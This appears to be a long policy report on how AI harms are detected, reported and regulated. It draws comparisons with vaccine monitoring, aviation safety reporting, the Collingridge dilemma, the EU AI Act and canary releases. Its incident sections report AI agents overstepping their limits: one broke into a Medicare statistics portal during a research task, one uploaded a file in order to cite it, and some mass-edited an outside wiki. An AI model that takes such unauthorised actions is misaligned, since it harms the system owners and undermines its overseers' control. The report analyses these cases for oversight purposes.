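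OpenAI's figures on its repair measure the chatbot's replies. From real conversations, OpenAI estimated that the October 2025 model gave 65–80% fewer inadequate replies than the August model. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. Like many of OpenAI's tests, this one drew on earlier models' failures, and a language model graded the answers. Clinicians compared the new model with a different one, the older GPT-4o, and counted 39–52% fewer bad replies. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

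None of these measures shows what happened to the users. A reply that meets OpenAI's standard may still not help the user, and the standard is open to dispute. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised one of OpenAI's own examples of a good reply. In it, a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT over real people, and ChatGPT replies that human company matters, then asks what makes talking to it better. User growth also offsets part of the improvement. If the share of users in distress stays the same, a 65% cut in the rate of bad replies leaves about half as many bad replies as before once users have grown from 800 million to 1.2 billion.

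Some harm builds up over many messages. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It later reported that its October model was over 95% reliable on a difficult set of long conversations. More recently, it called recognising risk that only becomes clear over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

The best-known experiment on emotional dependence is a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, according to MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The researchers varied features such as whether the chatbot spoke or wrote. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that voice made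 no clear difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without the chatbot, because all of them used it. It took place about two years after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment before.

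Loss of skill is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away and test people. In a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues (2024) gave some of them GPT-4 during mathematics lessons. Compared with students who had no AI, those with a standard chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version designed to give hints rather than answers largely avoided the loss. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), programmers who learned a new software library with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who learned it without AI.

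These trials lasted hours or weeks and tested people who were learning something new. It is less certain whether experienced people lose skills they already have, but a study of Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests they might. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the doctors' workload also rose, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison was possible only because the clinics had recorded their doctors' results before introducing AI, so a profession that adopts AI without keeping such records won't be able to make it later.

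### When mass use revealed the harm

Vaccine monitoring shows that wide use can reveal a harm quickly. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. By 13 April, after about 6.8 million doses, American health authorities had received six reports of a rare brain clot combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. They paused the vaccinations that day and lifted the pause ten days later with a warning. The trial before authorisation had about 44,000 participants, far too few to measure a risk of around one in a million, which required millions of doses.

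The clots were easy to connect with the vaccine because they usually appeared within two weeks of vaccination, and because clots rarely occur with low platelets. Health authorities knew how many people had received the vaccine. They also learned of the cases from doctors, so they didn't depend on the manufacturer's data. For illnesses that also occur without vaccination, the CDC works with large healthcare organizations whose records link vaccinations to later diagnoses. Each week, analysts compare the number of cases in these records with the number they would expect without the vaccine.

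American authorities stopped the use of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1999, the same year Vioxx went on sale in the United States. By that July, less than a year after the vaccine's approval, they had 15 reports of infants whose bowels had become blocked, mostly within two weeks of a dose. Vioxx stayed on the market for another five years. Safety monitoring for both products relied heavily on voluntary reports, but a blocked bowel in a healthy baby surprises doctors more than a heart attack in a 74-year-old.

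Some chatbot harms might show up in the same way. If someone with no history of mental illness becomes psychotic after days of intense conversation with a chatbot, a psychiatrist can ask about it, and the provider has a dated record of every message. Health authorities could compare the number of such cases with the usual rate if hospitals recorded the answers and providers shared the dates of use. Loneliness that deepens over several years, or a slow decline in people's ability to write or calculate, would still be much harder to trace.

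## Do the lessons of an AI failure reach everyone who needs them?

Even after someone traces a harm to its cause, other companies can repeat the failure if they never hear about it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed it. United told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

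### How airlines hear of each other's failures

Plane crashes lead to public investigations. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's aviation agency ICAO, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part, so American investigators can join the inquiry when a Boeing crashes in India. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and finish the final one within a year if possible, but often they don't. IATA found that only a little over half of the accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a final report.

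In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report near misses, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976 in response to the TWA crash. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it because it expected people to distrust a programme run by the agency that punishes them.

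According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who send in a report within ten days of a violation. The violation must have been accidental and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA removes the names and destroys the original reports, and it says that no reporter's identity has ever been breached.

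At first, about 400 reports arrived each month. Now more than 10,000 usually do, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and they can alert whoever can fix the problem. In February 2026 the program received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that its charts for pilots and its charts for controllers showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and it arranged a correction.

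The number of reports rose about 25-fold while flying became much safer, so the count partly measures people's willingness to report. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Airlines also pool their data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a programme in which the FAA and the industry have combined flight recordings and crew reports since 2007. The more than 40 airlines that take part operate nearly all American airline flights. An airline that notices a few badly flown approaches at one airport can find out whether its competitors have the same problem.

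None of these channels can force anyone to act. ASRS has no power to correct a hazard, and accident investigators can only make recommendations. Regulators make a lesson compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, like the ones that required the A320 software repair in November 2025. The FAA issues several hundred a year, and airlines can't legally fly an affected aircraft that hasn't been repaired by the deadline.

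### What the AI databases count

The best-known public record of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. People submit news stories and other published reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. A fatal car crash and a faked video of a celebrity each count as one incident. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. By comparison, NASA received about 106,000 safety reports in 2023 from American aviation alone.

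The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds news stories about AI. It separates incidents, in which an AI system did harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

Both projects depend mainly on journalists, who rarely hear of harm done in private. Neither measures how much AI is used, so neither can produce an incident rate. AI use was growing quickly, so incidents per user could have fallen despite the 56% rise. The rise could also reflect more newspaper coverage of AI. ASRS can't produce an accident rate either, but aviation has separate counts of crashes and flights. The databases are more useful as collections of examples. A company building a hiring tool, for instance, can search them for earlier mistakes.

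Companies know of failures that never reach the press. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models doing things that nobody had intended. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

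In one of the six incidents, in October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. Other developers didn't hear of it for eleven months. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI also warned that the six cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

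### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

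Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
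| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was rechecking old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of September, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed credentials, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

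Services Australia, the victim, also had reasons for secrecy. On 18 September its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect it, but staff were still checking what the model had done.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that it should have shared partial information much sooner. By then, the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and confirmed that agents had accessed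 data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Two weeks earlier, the deputy prime minister had described the contacts with three of the other sites as "entirely normal".

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had reported a newer breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could still choose whether to tell the government.

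### Would the law have required a report?

Several laws now oblige AI developers to report incidents, with different thresholds:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
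| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days for most harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53, for the most advanced models | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
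| New York's RAISE Act, for the largest developers | Similar to California | 72 hours |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A law like California's would have covered the TWA crash but not United's near miss six weeks earlier.

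The European code, which OpenAI had signed, might have covered the breach as a cyberattack. The five-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, would then have fallen on 17 August, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports under the code go to EU and national authorities and not to the public, so the Australian agency might still have heard nothing. Misbehaviour with no security breach or measurable harm is the kind of event ASRS exists to collect, but the article points out that it fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

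There is little evidence yet of how well these duties work. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California's law has applied since the start of 2026, but the state keeps individual reports confidential and will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

Australia may go further. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. They include considering mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour within a fixed time and exploring legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But the government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries cannot learn from them what went wrong.

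### Records that only the companies can search

AI could in principle spread lessons faster than aviation does, because the provider of a hosted model can log every interaction and search the logs for a newly discovered kind of failure. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data this way, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. It revealed the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, and until then nobody in Australia had noticed it.

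One company's failure can also prompt others to check their own models, which is worthwhile because models from different companies share many weaknesses. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no breaches of Australian government systems. It could do this only because the attack had become public.

Privacy limits who can search records of AI conversations. OpenAI uses AI models to look through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the chatbot upset or misled someone, but only where users' settings let the company use their data to improve its models. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and publish the rest, but a long conversation about someone's illness, job and marriage may identify them even without a name, which makes it much harder to share with outside researchers. A company could still run a search for those researchers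 and release only the counts.

Liability discourages companies from recording or sharing known faults, because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Australia is considering both protection for disclosures and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These are compatible, since the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) excludes crimes and accidents from its protection. But a company is in a different position from a pilot. If reporting gave a developer broad immunity, it could report everything and fix little. A reporting deadline would help, and OpenAI's 29-day delay would have exceeded the ten days that ASRS allows.

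Competition discourages disclosure too. A developer that publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that hides them, and a detailed report can reveal how it trains its models or show attackers which methods work. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report, which would also bind their competitors.

Finally, AI companies mostly investigate themselves. In aviation, a government body leads the inquiry under Annex 13, and the aircraft manufacturer supplies experts and data. OpenAI decides which of its own records to search, which cases count and what to publish. It could also redact the outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face attack.

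OpenAI's judgement about what to disclose has already failed at least once. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and Services Australia searched its own server logs to check whether the model had done more than OpenAI's email described. They could do this because the agents had left traces on computers that OpenAI didn't control.

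## Can laws and regulators act before a technology is entrenched?

Reports of harm help only while someone can still change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that governments usually learn about a technology's harms too late. While the technology is new, they could change it easily but don't know enough about those harms to justify interfering. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the rest of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called a technology entrenched when so much else depends on it that changing it means changing many other things.

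### The car in 1908

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarises Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but change was difficult.

In 1908, British MPs worried about cars mainly because of speed, dust and damage to roads. In July one of them, Harold Cox, asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle that could exceed 15 miles an hour, according to Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates. A week earlier he had suggested a sealed device that would cut the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed limit. In reply, the minister cited engineering difficulties and expense (Hansard, 1908).

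The debates suggest that Collingridge exaggerated both how little people knew early on and how easily they could have acted. MPs had already identified speed as a problem, and the remedy they wanted was neither simple nor cheap. They could not have objected to leaded petrol, which did not yet exist, but when it arrived, governments let sales continue despite Yandell Henderson's early warning. Collingridge used Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's expert, as an example of how a few experts can dominate a field.

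### Choosing what is easy to correct

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He meant that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage in the meantime, and that they can undo it quickly and cheaply.

David Collingridge looked for four warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. A country that relies on many small power stations can abandon a bad design after building a few. Changing course with a few very large stations wastes much more money and time, although they may produce cheaper electricity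 when nothing goes wrong.

Flexibility therefore has downsides, and Croy argues that nobody can tell early on whether its benefits will outweigh them. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that an engineer can judge how easily a system can be changed from the system alone, without predicting what will go wrong. But that doesn't show how much flexibility to build in, which depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be.

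Croy thinks people usually have some idea of what effects a new technology will have. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its makers could foresee far more of its effects than carmakers could in 1908. He recommends developing several alternatives at once and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

### Is it ever simply too early or too late?

Other critics reject the division into early and late stages. Genus and Stirling describe work on "mid-stream" approaches, in which researchers, users and outside experts keep adjusting a technology while engineers develop it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a solvable puzzle, because that makes the future look like something experts can design.

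When a technology is new, people may not yet agree on what counts as harm, though the dilemma makes it sound as if they only lack information. Experts could measure how much time teenagers spend with chatbots and still disagree about whether a chatbot friend is bad for them. Collingridge hoped that experts who disagreed could fall back on values they shared. Genus and Stirling point out that people dispute those values too, and that he never explained how to decide who should have a say or how to give people without power any influence. Collingridge did expect public debate to continue for as long as a technology was in use, rather than end with a single decision at the start.

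Later writers call law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes it partly to the public, which quickly gets used to new tools and expects better ones, and partly to governments, which have become worse at adapting.

Laws sometimes bring a technology's risks under control after it has spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that rich democracies have controlled many risks well since the 1970s. New factories and cars gave off familiar pollutants, so regulators understood the danger even when the machines were new. They usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

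Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an uncontrollable technology, yet it has killed far fewer people than he might have expected. The article cites an estimate that the Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, and another that pollution from American coal power killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Regulators controlled nuclear power and aviation despite incomplete knowledge because a few competent organizations ran the dangerous equipment and hardly anyone opposed strict rules.

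AI fits only part of this description. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five American companies building the most capable models, which is few enough to supervise. But strict rules have powerful opponents. The law review article also lists AI among technologies that are so loosely defined that a rule can easily cover the wrong things, and whose harm often depends on what users do with them.

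### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to regulate AI early. It creates a legal category called "high-risk" that covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

| Date | Stage of the EU AI Act | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | Not yet released |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the main points | About 100 million |
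| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 200 million |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, begin | 400 million |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 400–800 million |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | Over 1 billion |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | – |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | – |

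The European Commission acted early, proposing the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. But the proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready. EU lawmakers then passed an amendment that postponed these duties by 16 months. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

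The EU took about 39 months to get its AI Act from proposal to law. American driving, at its average early growth rate, would have increased by about 27% in that time, slowly enough for a legislature as fast as the EU's to keep up. At the growth rate of ChatGPT's weekly users since 2023, use would have increased about 17-fold.

American states started later and wrote narrower laws. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar bill, SB 315. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will give people rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about their jobs, loans or housing. Companies must file the first information on their risk assessments under those rules by April 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

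### Does software that can change overnight escape the dilemma?

A hosted chatbot seems to be the kind of technology Collingridge wanted, one that is easy to correct after release. No carmaker, in 1908 or now, could withdraw a faulty version from every user as quickly as OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

Quick withdrawal meets only part of Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision. People must also discover the mistake quickly, before it does much damage. Users noticed the flattery at once, but being able to update a model overnight doesn't help with emotional dependence or loss of skill until someone recognises the problem.

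Who can make the correction also matters. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge distinguished between how easily someone can fix a particular error and how easily society can steer the technology. Server-side updates make it easy for the provider to fix errors, but a regulator that wants a change still needs legal authority to demand it and evidence that will stand up in court.

Much of what grows up around a model is also harder to change than the model:

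- **Habits.** When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who were attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.
- **Firms and jobs.** Companies build products on a provider's model and reorganise their staff around it, so they can't go back overnight.
- **Infrastructure.** Data centres have all four of Collingridge's warning signs. They can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one, so they don't entrench any particular model, but their owners need heavy use of AI to continue if they are to recover their money.
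- **Open-weight copies.** Nobody can update or withdraw these.

The dilemma therefore does not apply to faults that people notice quickly in a hosted AI model. For harms that emerge slowly and for open-weight models, AI is in much the same position as the car, except that its use has grown much faster.

### A regulator that can block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed one way out of the Collingridge dilemma. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, and planned to use the evidence to design stricter rules later. Amodei thinks stricter rules are now needed, mainly because of the hacking abilities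 of Anthropic's Mythos models.

Amodei bases his proposal on the FAA, which has to certify an aircraft type before airlines can fly it. AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a government-authorised private body. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other risks grow faster. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. He would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

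The disclosure laws may have come too late for his plan. When he declared the evidence sufficient in June 2026, New York's law had not yet taken effect and California was still months from publishing its first summary of incident reports. The evidence that persuaded him came mostly from companies' own tests.

The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks, because the FAA's rules draw on decades of crash investigations and AI has no such record. Khan points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. She was writing about a rival proposal from OpenAI, but Amodei's list includes both risks. Even with settled aviation rules, the FAA certified the 737 MAX with MCAS after delegating much of the checking to Boeing.

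Testing capacity may be the tightest limit. If five companies each replaced their main model four times a year, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's free default in 2026, testers would receive a new model about every two and a half weeks. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release but could not block them, and companies could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Khan concludes that such a check would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Under Amodei's plan, a shortage of testers could instead delay safe models.

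Requiring a test before release could also delay repairs. OpenAI often fixes faults by releasing a new version, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new test. Testing every update would remove the speed that makes hosted models easy to correct, but exempting all updates would let a company pass the test and then change the model.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. Khan warns that this could happen under OpenAI's plan, because the agency would develop its measurements with the firms it measures. Expensive tests could also keep out small competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, and noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei's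 protections against favouritism would help companies that the government treats unfairly, but they would not help the public if the regulator grew too close to Anthropic. Khan suggests that because there are so few companies to test, the government could test them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

A check before release would also miss some of the failures that have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during the company's own tests and training. Amodei's four risks don't include flattery or emotional dependence. His plan does have one advantage over the pauses companies have chosen for themselves in 2026, since a company worried about a rival catching up couldn't end a government block.

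### Preparing for models that nobody can block

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into measures other than restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To make restrictions work, a government would have to control open-weight models too, and eventually perhaps what researchers may publish.

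They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. Their main example is computer security. When worms (programs that copy themselves across networks) began causing billions of dollars of damage, software makers paid people to report weaknesses, tested their programs automatically and distributed repairs faster. Governments did not restrict internet access. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best. To help prevent biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

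The essay concedes that attackers had the upper hand for a while before those defences improved, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected now. It says governments neglect resilience because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate and thousands of organizations have to act, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. Resilience therefore faces the same pacing problem as the AI Act. The essay is concerned with criminals and hostile states, so the resilience it describes does less for people harmed by their own use of a chatbot.

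The two proposals are closer than they first appear. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to restrictions that guard against unproven harms, fall on companies rather than wrongdoers, and bypass the normal legislative process. Amodei's plan would restrict companies, but he wants Congress to pass it and thinks the dangers are already proven. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

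The value of delaying attackers depends on how quickly defenders use the time. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills suggests that blocking a dangerous closed model might delay attackers by about half a year. If hospitals need a year to fix the weaknesses such a model could find, the delay halves the period in which attackers have the advantage. If they need three years, it shortens that period by only a sixth. If they have no money to start the work, the delay achieves almost nothing.

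## Can staged releases buy enough time to find faults?

In a staged release, a company gives a product to successively larger groups, with checks between the steps. It can do this without waiting for a regulator, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to find and repair faults. What the company learns at each step depends on the size of the group, how long the step lasts and how quickly any harm shows.

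### How a canary release works

In a canary release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and compares them with the rest. The name comes from the canaries coal miners carried underground, because poisonous gas affected the birds before the miners.

For a chatbot, the provider's routing software picks, say, 1% of users at random and keeps them on the new version, so that nobody switches between versions. The users are picked at random because staff and volunteers, though easier to recruit, use a product differently from other people.

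The provider also keeps a comparison group on the old version during the same days. If it compared the new version with last week's results instead, it might mistake the effect of a school holiday for an effect of the update.

Before the trial starts, the developer needs a stopping rule, such as ending the trial if bad replies become 10% more common. Otherwise people who want to launch can explain away a bad sign, much as OpenAI discounted its testers' unease before releasing the GPT-4o update it later rolled back. The rule must also account for repeated checking. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate will give a false alarm about 20% of the time if engineers check it ten times as the data come in and stop at the first alarm.

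If the trial fails, the routing software sends the canary group back to the old version, which the provider has kept running. If it passes, the provider raises the share of users on the new version to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then 100%.

### How many users does a trial need?

If a harm strikes each user with probability $p$, the chance that a trial with $n$ users contains at least one case is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

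The table shows the result for a harm that affects one user in 100,000. The last row is for 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Users in the trial | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 12,000,000 | 120 | Almost 100% |

Large providers can therefore run trials that a drug company could not. The 5,000 patients in Merck's trials before Vioxx was approved would have had a 5% chance of including even one such case.

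A case of harm can appear in the data and still go unrecognized. Suppose the harm looks like an illness that one user in 1,000 would get anyway during the trial. In a group of 12 million, about 12,000 people would fall ill without the new version and 12,120 with it. Chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 155 cases, so the extra 120 would not stand out.

To detect a rise from a rate $p_1$ to a rate $p_2$ with 80% probability, using the usual one-in-twenty standard for false alarms, each group needs about

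$$n = \frac{7.8\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

observations. A canary release would need about 235,000 graded replies each from GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor to detect the rise in forbidden sexual content, from 50 to 70 in every 100,000 replies, that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts. ChatGPT produces that many in minutes, and OpenAI has software to grade them. A small company that sells an AI tool to 50 clinics might need months.

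### Harm that appears after the trial

Adding users does not make a slow harm appear sooner. Suppose the 120 people in the largest trial become ill an average of 90 days after they start using the new version, and the share of these illnesses visible after $d$ days is $1 - e^{-d/90}$.

| Length of the trial | Cases visible by the end |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 |
| 14 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 58 |
| 90 days | 76 |

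A two-day trial would miss 117 of the 120 cases. The provider would then give the new version to everyone, and about 12,000 users would eventually be harmed. Some harms also cannot appear until some time has passed. In the trial that ended Vioxx's sales, the extra heart attacks and strokes emerged only after 18 months, so a two-day trial would have missed them however many patients it included.

Running a canary for 90 days would conflict with how often providers replace their models. ChatGPT's default model of August 2026 lasted 62 days.

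A provider could instead give almost everyone the new version after a few days and keep a "holdback group" of 1% on the old one for several months. This wouldn't protect the other 99%, but it would preserve the kind of comparison that researchers studying social media lack. The holdback group would miss improvements, including safety repairs. If both versions made people lonelier by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference, so the provider would also need a group of people who don't use the chatbot at all.

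### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The most damaging software update of recent years had a fault that a canary release would easily have caught. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In 2024, customers could test new versions of Falcon before installing them, but CrowdStrike sent small files describing new attack methods to every computer running Falcon at once. Speed matters for these files because attackers can exploit a new method within hours.

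At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out Channel File 291, a file for its Falcon security software. One of the file's rules told Falcon to examine 21 items of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing item, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March and had sent out several others without trouble. In all of those, the 21st item was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for that item. The programmers of the company's automatic checker for new files had wrongly assumed that Falcon supplied all 21 items. CrowdStrike trusted the checker and the earlier successes and sent the file to its customers.

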